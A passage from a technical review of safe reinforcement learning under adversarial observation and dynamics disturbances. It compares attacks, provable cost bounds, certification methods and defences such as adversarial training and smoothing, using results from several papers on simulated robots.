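Suppose the delivery robot has a violation in 40% of attacked episodes and 0.1% of others. If one episode in 10,000 is attacked, the overall rate is 0.104%, almost the same as with no attacks. If one in 100 is attacked, it is about 0.5%. Testing the policy provides estimates of the 40% and the 0.1%, but not of the fraction of episodes that are attacked. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often language models break their safety policies, explicitly assumes a fraction of adversarial users and calculates the violation rate for that fraction.

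Past records are a poor guide to a because attackers respond to results. A company that has never been attacked may be attacked several times in the week after someone publishes an attack that works. An attacker can also try repeatedly. An attack that succeeds in 1% of episodes has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

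## Finding provable upper limits on worst-case cost

An attack gives a lower bound on a policy's worst-case cost, and a proof gives an upper bound. Suppose the strongest attack found against the delivery robot raises its mean cost to 12, and a proof limits the mean cost to 70 for the same set of disturbances. The worst-case cost is between 12 and 70, so it is still unknown whether the policy stays within a budget of 25 under all of those disturbances.

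A wide gap between the proven limit and the worst result found under attack may mean that a stronger attack exists or that the proof allows for events that can't happen, and comparing the two figures isn't enough to tell which. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) certifies a minimum reward when training data is corrupted, and its agents did much better than that minimum under attack. The paper attributes this to worst-case guarantees being conservative, but weak attacks would produce the same pattern.

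Occasionally the gap between the highest cost an attack reaches and the upper limit is narrow without any proof. Liu and colleagues' attack on Car-Run reached a cost of 184, and no 200-step episode could cost more than 200. For a policy that withstands every attack, the assessor needs a tighter upper limit than the episode length. Solving the robust Bellman equation gives one for small models, but a network trained to approximate the solution, such as Xu and colleagues' worst-case cost network, gives only an estimate, which may be too low.

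### A limit based on smoothness

Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit from how smoothly the policy responds to its observations. They assume a constant L such that, for any two observations s and s′,

D_TV[π(·|s′), π(·|s)] ≤ L‖s′ − s‖.

D_TV is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the two observations. An adversary that can change an observation by at most ε can therefore change the probability of any action by at most Lε.

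Suppose the adversary falsifies the observation in one state s and then stops. The expected discounted cost from s rises by at most

2Lε(p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

C_m is the highest possible cost of a step, γ is the discount factor, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of moving from s directly into an unsafe state. The first term in the brackets covers the cost of the next step and the second covers the most that all later steps could cost. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and C_m = 1, one false observation adds at most about 10.

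If the attack continues for the whole episode, and the policy meets a discounted budget d without an attack, the limit becomes

d + 2LεC_m [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] [p_max + γ/(1 − γ)],

where p_max is the highest p_s of any state. With the same numbers, the added term is

0.1 × (100 + 1,980) × (p_max + 99),

which is between 20,592 and 20,800. A discounted cost can never exceed 100 at this discount factor, so the limit is correct but useless. Yet the policy in this example is fairly smooth, since a false observation changes the probability of any action by at most five percentage points.

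Even with a budget of zero, the limit falls below 100 only if Lε is less than about 0.0025. To guarantee that the attack adds no more than 5 to the discounted cost, Lε would have to be about 0.00023.

Liu and colleagues call the limit tight because the added term disappears when Lε is zero, but this shows only that the formula is exact when the attack has no effect. They also take p_s as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but following it barely lowers the limit. Reducing p_max from 1 to 0 lowers the added term by only 1%, because the rest of that term still assumes the worst possible future.

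### How much better a smoothness limit could be

A more direct argument removes much of the excess. Imagine running the attacked and unattacked robots side by side with the same random numbers. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most Lε, so they are still doing the same thing after t + 1 steps with probability at least (1 − Lε)^(t+1). Counting the full cost of every step after they part gives an added discounted cost of at most

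C_m [1/(1 − γ) − (1 − Lε)/(1 − γ(1 − Lε))].

In the example this is 84, which is now below 100. No formula that uses only L, ε, γ and C_m can give a lower figure, because an adversary that causes wrong actions 5% of the time adds the full 84 if a single wrong action traps the robot in a hazard zone permanently.

For the delivery robot's undiscounted cost, the same argument gives an upper limit of 981 on the added cost, out of a possible 1,000. To limit the added cost to 25, Lε would have to be about 0.00005. Small chances of a wrong action add up over a long episode, so finding a useful limit requires information about what happens after a mistake.

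Averaging over states gives a tighter bound if the policy is sensitive in only a few of them. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds the loss of reward using the largest change in action probabilities at each state, averaged over the states that the unattacked policy visits. The same reasoning works for cost. With γ = 0.99 and C_m = 1, the added discounted cost is at most 10,000 times that average. A robot that reacts sharply at one doorway but smoothly everywhere else would have a tighter bound, though the average must still be 0.0005 or less to limit the added cost to 5.

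All these limits fail for a policy that outputs a single steering angle for each input, rather than a distribution over angles. Even a tiny change to the angle moves all the probability to a different action, so the total variation distance is 1. No finite L therefore exists unless the policy ignores its input.

### Adding noise to limit a violation rate

Policy smoothing avoids the need to know L by adding random noise to every observation. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses it to certify a minimum expected return against an adversary with a total allowance τ for the whole episode:

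√(‖δ_0‖² + ‖δ_1‖² + …) ≤ τ,

where δ_t is the change to the observation at step t. The underlying inequality applies to any event in an episode, including going over budget. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the noisy policy goes over budget in a fraction p of episodes without an attack. Under attack, the over-budget rate is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 1% and τ equals σ, the limit is 9.2%. The tester still has to estimate p from a finite number of episodes, so the result holds only with the corresponding statistical confidence.

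An adversary that may change every observation by 0.05 for 1,000 steps needs a total allowance of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. With σ = 0.2, the guaranteed limit is then almost exactly 100%. Lowering it to 9.2% would require noise 32 times as large as the change at each step, which would probably leave the robot unable to find its way. Smoothing works better against an attacker who can interfere only briefly than against one who controls a sensor throughout the run.

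Most of this work certifies a minimum on reward, which cannot replace a limit on cost. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies expected utilities of total reward. It found that training policies to be more risk-averse first raised the certified minimum, then lowered it as the policies became too cautious.

### States from which the agent can stay safe

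One can also try to prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state, which doesn't require adding up costs. If the proof succeeds, the mean cost, the violation rates and the tail cost are all zero.

In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) give each state x a margin h(x), which is negative if the state is unsafe. A robot can have a positive margin and still be unable to avoid an unsafe state, for example if it is travelling too fast to stop. They therefore look for the robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can stay safe forever under any permitted disturbance.

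One test case is an object that moves along a line. Its position and velocity must both stay between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, and the adversary by up to 0.5. At a speed of 1, the object needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without an adversary. If the adversary opposes the braking with full force, the net deceleration is only 0.5 and the stopping distance doubles to 1. An object moving at that speed toward the limit at position 2 must therefore start braking by position 1.5 without an adversary and by position 1 with one. About five-sixths of the safe states are in the invariant set without an adversary, and two-thirds with one.

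To find this set in general, Li and colleagues compute the worst margin that the agent will ever have:

V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of min over a of V(x′)}.

Here u is the agent's action, a is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. The robust invariant set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. The algorithm evaluates a policy against its worst disturbance, switches to the actions with the best worst-case margin, and repeats. Li and colleagues prove that the values never get worse and converge to the best possible ones if there are finitely many states and actions.

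To make the calculation converge, they add a discount factor γ_h:

V(x) = (1 − γ_h)h(x) + γ_h min{h(x), max over u of min over a of V(x′)}.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a state has a margin of 1 but leads inevitably to a state with a margin of −0.005, from which the robot recovers at once. With γ_h = 0.99, the first state's value is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.005, or about +0.005. Li and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as γ_h approaches 1, and they assume that γ_h is close enough to 1. An assessor would have to check that assumption.

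### What the proof covers when networks replace the table

The proof applies to a table with an entry for every state. For continuous problems, Li and colleagues instead train neural networks to represent the safety value, the safest policy and the adversary. On the moving object, the learned boundary closely matched the true one, which they could calculate exactly, but this comparison is not available for most robots.

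Li and colleagues' full algorithm, SAC-RIS, also earns reward. It learned to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a simulated quadrotor within a height limit. The policies from five training runs had no violations when tested against the algorithm's own learned adversary, while two algorithms trained without disturbances violated the limits substantially. The adversary is a trained network that may have missed a stronger attack, so this result does not prove that violations are impossible, although Li and colleagues describe the adversary as the worst case. SAC-RIS often violated the limits during training, and they advise training it only in a simulator.

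SAC-RIS also departs from the theory by using one Lagrange multiplier on the average safety value of the recorded states, so large margins in some states can offset negative values in others. Li and colleagues criticise constraints on mean cost for the same weakness.

The follow-up by Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, uses a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. It also adds a second adversary that attacks reward. Inside the robust invariant set, the agent maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that keep it in the set. Outside the set, it tries to limit the violation. The proof again requires finitely many states and actions, as well as deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current state, action and disturbance fully determine the next state.

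The practical version, DRAC, again relies on neural networks. Li and colleagues tested it on a pole-balancing cart, a racing car and a two-legged walker. A table for the walker would be impractically large, because 17 numbers describe its state and even ten values for each would make 10¹⁷ states. Of the six algorithms tested, only DRAC and SAC-RIS stayed safe in all three conditions, which were no adversary, an attack on safety and an attack on reward. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS. These adversaries also came from DRAC's own training.

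In both papers, the adversary applies forces or changes the motor thrust, while the agent still knows its true state. The proof doesn't cover false observations, which might make the agent brake in the wrong place for a hazard zone.

### Verifying a learned safe set

A network can find a candidate safe set without providing a guarantee, and a separate program can then check that set. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) require that every state the network accepts be safe and that a fixed backup controller lead from it to another accepted state. If both conditions hold, the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, starting from any accepted state.

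Clement and colleagues first look for states that break a condition and retrain the network on them. An ordinary attack search can miss violations, so they use randomised decision trees to map whole regions of these states. When the search finds nothing more, a mixed-integer linear program checks the entire range of states and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Only this last check provides the guarantee, and it can take a very long time for a large network.

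The verified set then acts as a shield, which allows the learned policy's next action if it would keep the system in the set and otherwise switches to the backup controller. The learned policy can therefore be arbitrarily large and unpredictable. The method generally produced larger verified regions, and verification was faster on the tested systems. A shielded racing car had no violations in simulation or on a real track.

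The proof assumes that a neural network model of the system under the backup controller matches the real system exactly within the verified set, and it doesn't account for an adversary. A designer could allow for model error and attacks by adding a margin. If an error of size η in the next state can change the certificate's value by at most Kη, the verifier should require the next value to be at least Kη inside the boundary. Fewer states are likely to qualify as the margin grows.

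The size of the verified set matters because a network that accepts no states trivially satisfies both conditions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) proposes judging a verified certificate by the volume of its safe set. It also describes a weaker check, which shows that states whose learned value exceeds a margin stay safe for a finite time with high probability. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) addresses the tendency of earlier methods to shrink the safe set, using a network design that makes it possible to verify a filter learned without a model of the dynamics.

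A shield can also fail if it receives a false state. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses attacks on perception by combining safe sets with neural network verification, which calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given range. The paper defines a set of states from which no action or disturbance can take the robot out of the safe region in one step. If every state consistent with the falsified image is in that set, the robot can safely take any action for that step.

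### Certifying a policy under false observations

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify a complete policy against false images. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and another uses the estimate to choose an action. Their algorithm, TASC, tries increasing values of ε. For each one, it does the following:

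1. Calculate a range that contains every position estimate the adversary could cause by changing the image by up to ε.
2. Calculate limits on the value the second network could give each action over that range, and rule out any action that another is certain to beat.
3. Simulate every remaining action, and repeat the calculation at each state it leads to.
4. If any branch reaches an unsafe state, stop and return the previous ε. If none does within the chosen number of steps, certify this ε and try the next.

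The certificate is sound because the tree contains every action that the adversary could cause, and possibly some that it couldn't. Those extra actions can make the certified ε too small but never too large. The certificate is a proof about the actual networks, unlike the learned safety values of SAC-RIS and DRAC.

It also relies on strong assumptions, namely that transitions are deterministic, the starting state is known, and the simulator can produce the result of any action. Wu and colleagues tested three driving scenarios over 5, 10 and 15 steps. With 15 steps, TASC explored less than 0.001% of the full tree. The search takes little computation when the adversary has few choices, but an adversary that could choose between two actions at every step would create 32,768 paths over 15 steps and about 10³⁰¹ over the delivery robot's 1,000 steps.

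Ordinary training and a basic form of training against attacks both produced policies with no meaningful certified ε. Methods that trained on the calculated limits did better, and a hybrid of two of them gave the best balance of reward and certified safety across the three scenarios.

A certificate for 15 steps guarantees less than a robust invariant set, because a car that is safe at step 15 may already be too close to another vehicle to avoid a crash at step 16. Requiring every branch to end in a robust invariant set would extend the guarantee beyond step 15, provided the car had reliable observations after that step or another defence against false ones.

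Each certificate also covers only one starting state, but a tester can combine many. Suppose the tester picks 100 starting states at random and TASC certifies all of them for the adversary's ε. The binomial limit for 100 clean episodes then gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of starting states are uncertified. No permitted attack can succeed from a certified state, so the worst-case unsafe-episode rate over those 15 steps is also at most 3%, with the same confidence.

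### When the disturbance leaves the assumed set

All these guarantees depend on the disturbances assumed in the proof. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) notes that a safe region calculated from the wrong disturbances no longer gives a dependable guarantee. In Li and colleagues' test, the moving object is just safe when it starts at position 1 with a speed of 1, if the adversary's push is at most 0.5. If the push is 0.6, the object crosses the boundary at a speed of about 0.45. If the push is more than 1, the brakes cannot slow the object at all.

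A tester can still obtain a limit if such disturbances are rare. Suppose the delivery robot always starts in a proven robust invariant set and follows a policy that keeps it there, and the disturbance falls outside the assumed set in at most a fraction q of episodes. The unsafe-episode rate is then at most q. Since an episode can cost up to 1,000, the mean cost is at most 1,000q, so meeting the budget of 25 requires q to be at most 2.5%.

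Sensor records can support an estimate of q when the errors are accidental, but not when they come from a deliberate attacker, who may choose a disturbance precisely because the proof excludes it.

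## Training a policy to stay within the worst-case budget

If a policy goes over budget under attack, the designer can retrain it against an adversary. Liu and colleagues did this for the six simulated tasks on which their undefended policies had failed. On Car-Run, the highest mean cost under any of their five attacks fell from about 184 to almost zero, while reward without an attack fell from 561 to 506. On the other tasks, the retrained policies were less safe than on Car-Run and lost a larger share of their reward.

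### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. At every step, the adversary picks a false observation within the current limit ε, the policy acts on it, and the simulator records the true reward and cost.
2. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ in the usual way, using the rewards and costs from this batch.
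3. Update the reward and cost critics, which the adversary will use to choose its next false observations.
4. Widen ε slightly, until it reaches the value that the finished policy must withstand.

The multiplier λ now depends on the cost under attack. In ordinary training, a delivery robot that passes 2 cm from a hazard zone incurs no cost, so λ falls and training does not push the robot further away. If an adversary can shift the robot's reported position by 5 cm, the same route incurs a cost and the robot learns to leave more room.

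Liu and colleagues increase ε gradually because a strong adversary at the start of training can stop the agent from exploring. An untrained robot whose position reading is always 10 cm wrong may find that every route leads through a hazard, and learn to stand still. If the error starts at 1 cm, the robot can first learn to deliver parcels and then adjust its routes as the error grows.

The method needs a lot of computation. Training used 4 million attacked steps on Car-Run and 64 million on Ant-Circle, and the adversary had to search for a false observation at each step. Training one agent took four hours to seven days on four processors. The designer also has to attack the agent while it collects data, which is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot.

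### Safety against one attack or all of them

A policy that stays within its limit under an exact cost-maximising attack is safe against every permitted attack. Liu and colleagues claim this guarantee for policies trained with their MC attack, but MC only approximates the maximum.

Part of the error comes from the critic, which predicts the cost of a single false reading even though training applies one at every step. A designer could correct this by training the critic with the action the policy takes on the next falsified observation. The critic would then estimate the cost of a continuing attack, though the estimate could still be wrong.

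This gap matters in practice. The policies trained with the MC attack had mean costs between 0 and 3 under that attack, within the limit of 5 on all six tasks. Under the MR attack, which maximises reward, they exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, with costs from 5.3 to 13.5. An exact cost-maximising attack would have caused costs at least that high.

The table gives the reward without an attack and the highest mean cost under any of the five attacks (random, MAD, AMAD, MC and MR).

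| Task | Undefended: reward | Highest cost | Trained with MC: reward | Highest cost | Trained with MR: reward | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 184.1 | 506 | 0.02 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 79.0 | 263 | 13.5 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 120.7 | 615 | 5.3 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 89.2 | 270 | 9.0 | 275 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 42.0 | 310 | 11.2 | 358 | 12.3 |
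| Ant-Circle | 187 | 80.6 | 122 | 9.0 | 123 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training made every policy much safer, but training with MC kept cost within the limit under all five attacks on only one task, and training with MR did so on three. MR was the better training attack on four tasks, although it does not try to increase cost. A designer could also run several attacks during training and use whichever causes the highest cost in each batch.

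The choice of training attack matters even more when the attack is weak. Liu and colleagues also trained policies under random noise. On Car-Run, the policy trained this way had a cost of 1 under random noise and 184 under the MC attack, the same as with no defence. On Car-Circle, this training raised the cost under the MAD attack from 5 to 104.

### The price in reward

Retraining with the MC attack reduced unattacked reward by 10% on Car-Run, 40% on Car-Circle and 56% on Drone-Circle. Reward on Car-Run comes mainly from distance covered, so the 10% drop would be consistent with the car driving about 10% slower. Under the MC attack, the retrained car's reward rose from 506 to 553, still below the undefended car's unattacked reward of 561. The attack probably made the car drive closer to the speed limit without exceeding it.

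Reward falls more on the Circle tasks, probably because staying away from the edge of the safe area also takes the robot off the path that earns the most reward.

Without an attack, the policy trained with MC earned 397 less reward on Drone-Circle than the undefended one, but under the MC attack it earned 240 more. It would therefore earn more overall only if at least 62% of episodes came under that attack, so for most operators the reason to accept the lower reward is safety.

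Some of the lost reward may be due to the training algorithm. With FOCOPS, the policy trained with MR on Car-Circle had a reward of 306, compared with 304 for the undefended policy, and its highest cost under the MAD, MC and MR attacks was 1.6 instead of 49. The undefended FOCOPS policy already earned far less reward than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy but was still unsafe under attack, so low reward doesn't mean that a policy has a useful safety margin.

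### Smoothing the policy's outputs

Another defence trains the policy to respond similarly to similar observations. SA-PPOL (the SA stands for state-adversarial) collects ordinary episodes, finds a false observation s̃ for each state, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

β D_KL[π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃)].

The penalty is zero if the policy gives every action the same probability for s̃ as for s, and β sets the penalty's weight. The original method chooses s̃ with the MAD attack. Liu and colleagues also tried the MC and MR attacks.

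| Training method | Car-Run: reward | Cost, MC | Cost, MR | Car-Circle: reward | Cost, MC | Cost, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 447 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Smoothing, MAD | 534 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 436 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Smoothing, MC | 552 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 439 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Smoothing, MR | 549 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 420 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial training, MC | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
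| Adversarial training, MR | 498 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 275 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

On Car-Circle, smoothing kept nearly all the reward but gave no useful protection. One likely reason is that SA-PPOL collects its episodes without an attack. The multiplier then responds to a cost near zero, so the policy doesn't learn to stay away from the boundary. The penalty makes the policy's actions change less under attack, but even a small change can cause a violation if the robot is already at the boundary. For example, a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second with a steady heading error of 1 degree drifts 2.6 cm sideways each second, which is enough to take it into a hazard zone 2 cm away.

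Smoothing with the MC attack worked well on Car-Run, where costs were about 3 and the policy lost less than 2% of its reward. Perhaps small errors in speed are easier to contain than small errors in steering, which add up to a large error in position.

When the penalty used MC or MR, training sometimes failed altogether. Liu and colleagues explain that these attacks select observations that lead to high reward. The penalty then makes the policy treat those observations like the original ones, where it earned less, which discourages it from exploring rewarding behaviour. On Ant-Circle, both versions ended with a reward of about 0.6, compared with 187 for the undefended ant.

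### A study that favours smoothing

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested defended policies released by Liu and colleagues and reached a different ranking. Its attacker works through a substitute policy built from recordings of safe behaviour. The mean costs at ε = 0.10 were:

| Training method | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
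|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training, MC | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, MR | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothing, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, MC | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, MR | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded (reward near zero) |

Smoothing reduced cost on every task, while adversarial training reduced it on only some, but the tests differed. The later study allowed larger disturbances than those used in training, twice as large for the car and four times as large for the drone. It also used one policy per training method and task instead of five, and its DroneRun episodes lasted up to 300 steps instead of 100.

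The larger ε may explain much of the poor result for adversarial training. A robot that has learned to leave 6 cm of clearance against a 5 cm error is not protected against a 10 cm error. The new attack may also find weaknesses that the training attacks missed, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using only results at ε = 0.10.

The DroneRun results don't establish that adversarial training made the policy less safe. Costs were 108 and 210 with adversarial training and 66 without it, but the attack was unusually weak against the undefended drone. It caused a cost of 267 when it used that drone's own policy network instead of a substitute.

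The best result for smoothing also needs caution. The CarCircle policy smoothed with MC had a cost of only 0.8 at ε = 0.10, or 7.5 when the attack used the policy's own network. But at ε = 0.05, five policies trained this way had a mean cost of 91.1 under Liu and colleagues' MC attack, with a standard deviation of 16.8. If that standard deviation covers all 250 episodes, none of the five policies can have had a mean cost below about 57, because a lower mean for any one of them would have made the standard deviation larger than 16.8. If the released policy was one of these five, its worst-case cost at ε = 0.10 is at least about 57, and the 0.8 reflects a weak attack.

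The two studies are therefore compatible. Smoothing seems to help against an attacker who must develop the attack on a substitute policy, since an observation that changes the substitute's action may barely change the smoothed policy's action. An attacker with the policy's own critics can search for the observations that still do damage. Smoothing lowered reward here too. In the later paper, a smoothed policy earned 553 on DroneRun without an attack, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

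In the same study, ordinary FOCOPS training without an adversary produced the cautious CarRun policies that had zero cost up to ε = 0.10. They drove more slowly than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car and earned 7 to 15% less reward. This result is weaker than a worst-case guarantee, and the policies failed at ε = 0.20, but a designer could try training with a lower speed limit before using adversarial training.

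The study also tried to protect policies by spoiling the recordings an attacker might use, either by adding noise to the observations or actions or by mixing in episodes from a random policy. On DroneCircle, this reduced the cost the attack caused in 14 of 15 conditions, but it also made the recordings much less useful for teaching another robot. On DroneRun, some of the spoiled recordings produced stronger attacks, one of which caused 25 times the cost. Spoiling the recordings is therefore a poor substitute for retraining the policy.

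### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

TCRL, the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the attacker with a network that estimates worst-case cost. For each state, it calculates the lowest and highest action that any observation in the ball could cause, by passing bounds through the layers of the policy network. It then updates its cost estimate with the worst action in that range:

target = c + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′, π) of Q(s′, a′).

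Q is the network's estimate and Ω(s′, π) is the set of actions the adversary could cause in the next state s′. If false readings can make the delivery robot steer anywhere from 2 degrees left to 5 degrees right, and the predicted cost rises from 1 to 12 across that range, the target uses the highest cost, 12. A Lagrange multiplier keeps this worst-case estimate within the limit.

The extended abstract that Xu and colleagues published at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, defines the worst-case cost with a maximum but prints a minimum in the network's training target. The full paper has the same mismatch, and its proof also uses a minimum. With a minimum, the robot's target would use 1 instead of 12, and the network would learn the cost under the most helpful false reading. The proof that repeated updates converge works for either version, so it does not show which one the experiments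 used. Anyone implementing the method should use the maximum.

TCRL also adds two constraints on the sequence of rewards, aimed at attackers whose disturbances build up gradually. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps. The other limits how quickly the entropy of recent rewards changes, where entropy measures how evenly the rewards are spread across bins. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker uses past rewards to model the reward function, and that these constraints make this harder. But the attacker in their experiments uses critics for reward and cost, so it doesn't need to infer either from past rewards.

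They tested TCRL on four tasks, with 50 episodes and ten random seeds per result. The table gives mean costs under their gradual, or temporally coupled, attack and under the ordinary MC attack. "Adversarial" means adversarial training with MC.

| Task | Gradual attack: undefended | Adversarial | TCRL | MC attack: adversarial | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
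| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Under the gradual attack, TCRL had the lowest cost on every task, though its advantage was large only for the ball. Without an attack, TCRL earned a reward of 669 on Ball-Circle, compared with 559 for adversarial training and 808 for the undefended policy. Across the four tasks, TCRL earned 7% to 17% less reward than the undefended policy.

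Under the MC attack, adversarial training was safer than TCRL on all four tasks. TCRL failed on three of them by the limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used. This counts against TCRL's worst-case estimate, which is supposed to cover every false observation in the ball, whether or not the disturbance builds up gradually.

The gradual attack was also probably weak against TCRL. It is designed to minimise reward minus a weight times cost, with the weight below 1. On Car-Run, TCRL earned a reward of 760 at zero cost without the attack, and 900 at a cost of 0.18 with it. The attacker would have done better on this objective by leaving the observations unchanged, and the same is true on the other three tasks. TCRL's low costs under this attack are therefore weak evidence that it is safe against gradual disturbances in general.

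Xu and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the cost network, costs under the gradual attack rose to between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the reward constraints, reward fell on all four tasks, but cost fell to zero on two of them and rose by at most about 1 on the other two. The protection therefore seems to come from the cost network, while the reward constraints mainly help the policy get more reward under attack.

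### Training for uncertain dynamics

A policy that withstands false observations may still fail when the dynamics change, such as on a wet floor. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method for handling such changes. Its algorithms train on a set of possible dynamics instead of against a trained attacker. At each update, the cost critic uses the dynamics with the highest future cost, and λ rises if this worst-case cost is over the limit.

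Two objectives limit the worst-case cost. Robust Constrained (RC) maximises ordinary reward under that limit. Robust Return Robust Constrained (R3C) maximises worst-case reward instead, and the dynamics that give the worst reward may differ from those that give the worst cost. For example, suppose the delivery robot's next state has a predicted reward of 40 and cost of 3 on a dry floor, and a reward of 45 and cost of 11 on a wet one. R3C uses the lower reward, 40 from the dry floor, and the higher cost, 11 from the wet floor.

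Mankowitz and colleagues built these objectives into two existing algorithms and tested them on simulated carts, walkers and four-legged robots. They changed properties such as the length of a pole or a walker's thigh, and report that their algorithms performed better under these changes than the non-robust versions across six tasks. Newer algorithms for uncertain dynamics, such as RRPO and RHC-UCRL, keep the worst-case constraint but replace the ordinary Lagrangian penalty.

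To measure safety, Mankowitz and colleagues used constraint overshoot:

max(0, J_c(π) − d).

A mean cost of 31 with a budget of 25 gives an overshoot of 6, and any mean cost within budget gives zero. If the tester calculates the overshoot for each floor separately, a low cost on a dry floor therefore can't offset a violation on a wet one. But episodes on the same floor can offset each other, because the formula averages their costs before it sets negative values to zero. If half the episodes cost 50 and the rest cost nothing, the overshoot is zero, even though half the episodes exceed the budget and the average overrun across all episodes is 12.5.

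### When retraining has failed

A policy that has stopped doing its task can look very safe. Liu and colleagues used a 30% minimum reward to exclude such policies, but this threshold is lenient, since their Drone-Circle policy trained with MC passed with 44%. Before training, the designer should choose a minimum reward that reflects how much work the robot has to do.

Averages can also hide failed training runs. On Ant-Run, smoothing with MC gave a mean reward of 383 with a standard deviation of 257, while undefended training gave 703 with a standard deviation of 4. Some runs probably learned to move well and others barely learned. The average cost without an attack was 5.7, already over the limit. A designer should look at each run separately before deciding whether to keep the best one or change the training method.

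Retesting should start without an attack, because robust training can make ordinary behaviour worse. The tester should then run every earlier attack, including those not used in training. Any critics these attacks use should be trained afresh for the new policy, because a critic for the old policy predicts the cost of behaviour that may no longer occur. Random noise and attacks through a substitute policy are still useful, since gradient-based search can stall on a smoothed policy. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, recordings from undefended policies worked better than the target's own recordings against three of nine adversarially trained policies, at every ε tested, so the tester should try both kinds of recordings.

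Testing above the training ε shows how quickly the protection fails as ε increases. A robot that must also cope with wet floors or motor errors needs separate tests for them, even if it was trained only against false observations.

The retest also has to count violations. Liu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* report mean costs for defences but not violation rates, and constraint overshoot also depends only on the mean. Sometimes the mean is low enough to show that few episodes were unsafe. On Car-Run, the policy trained with MC had a mean cost of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14 under the MR attack, as would happen if five of 250 episodes had one unsafe step each, so at most about 2% of the episodes can have been unsafe. On Car-Circle, the policy trained with MR had a mean cost of 2.21 under the MC attack, well within the limit of 5, but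 up to 37% of its episodes could have exceeded that limit.
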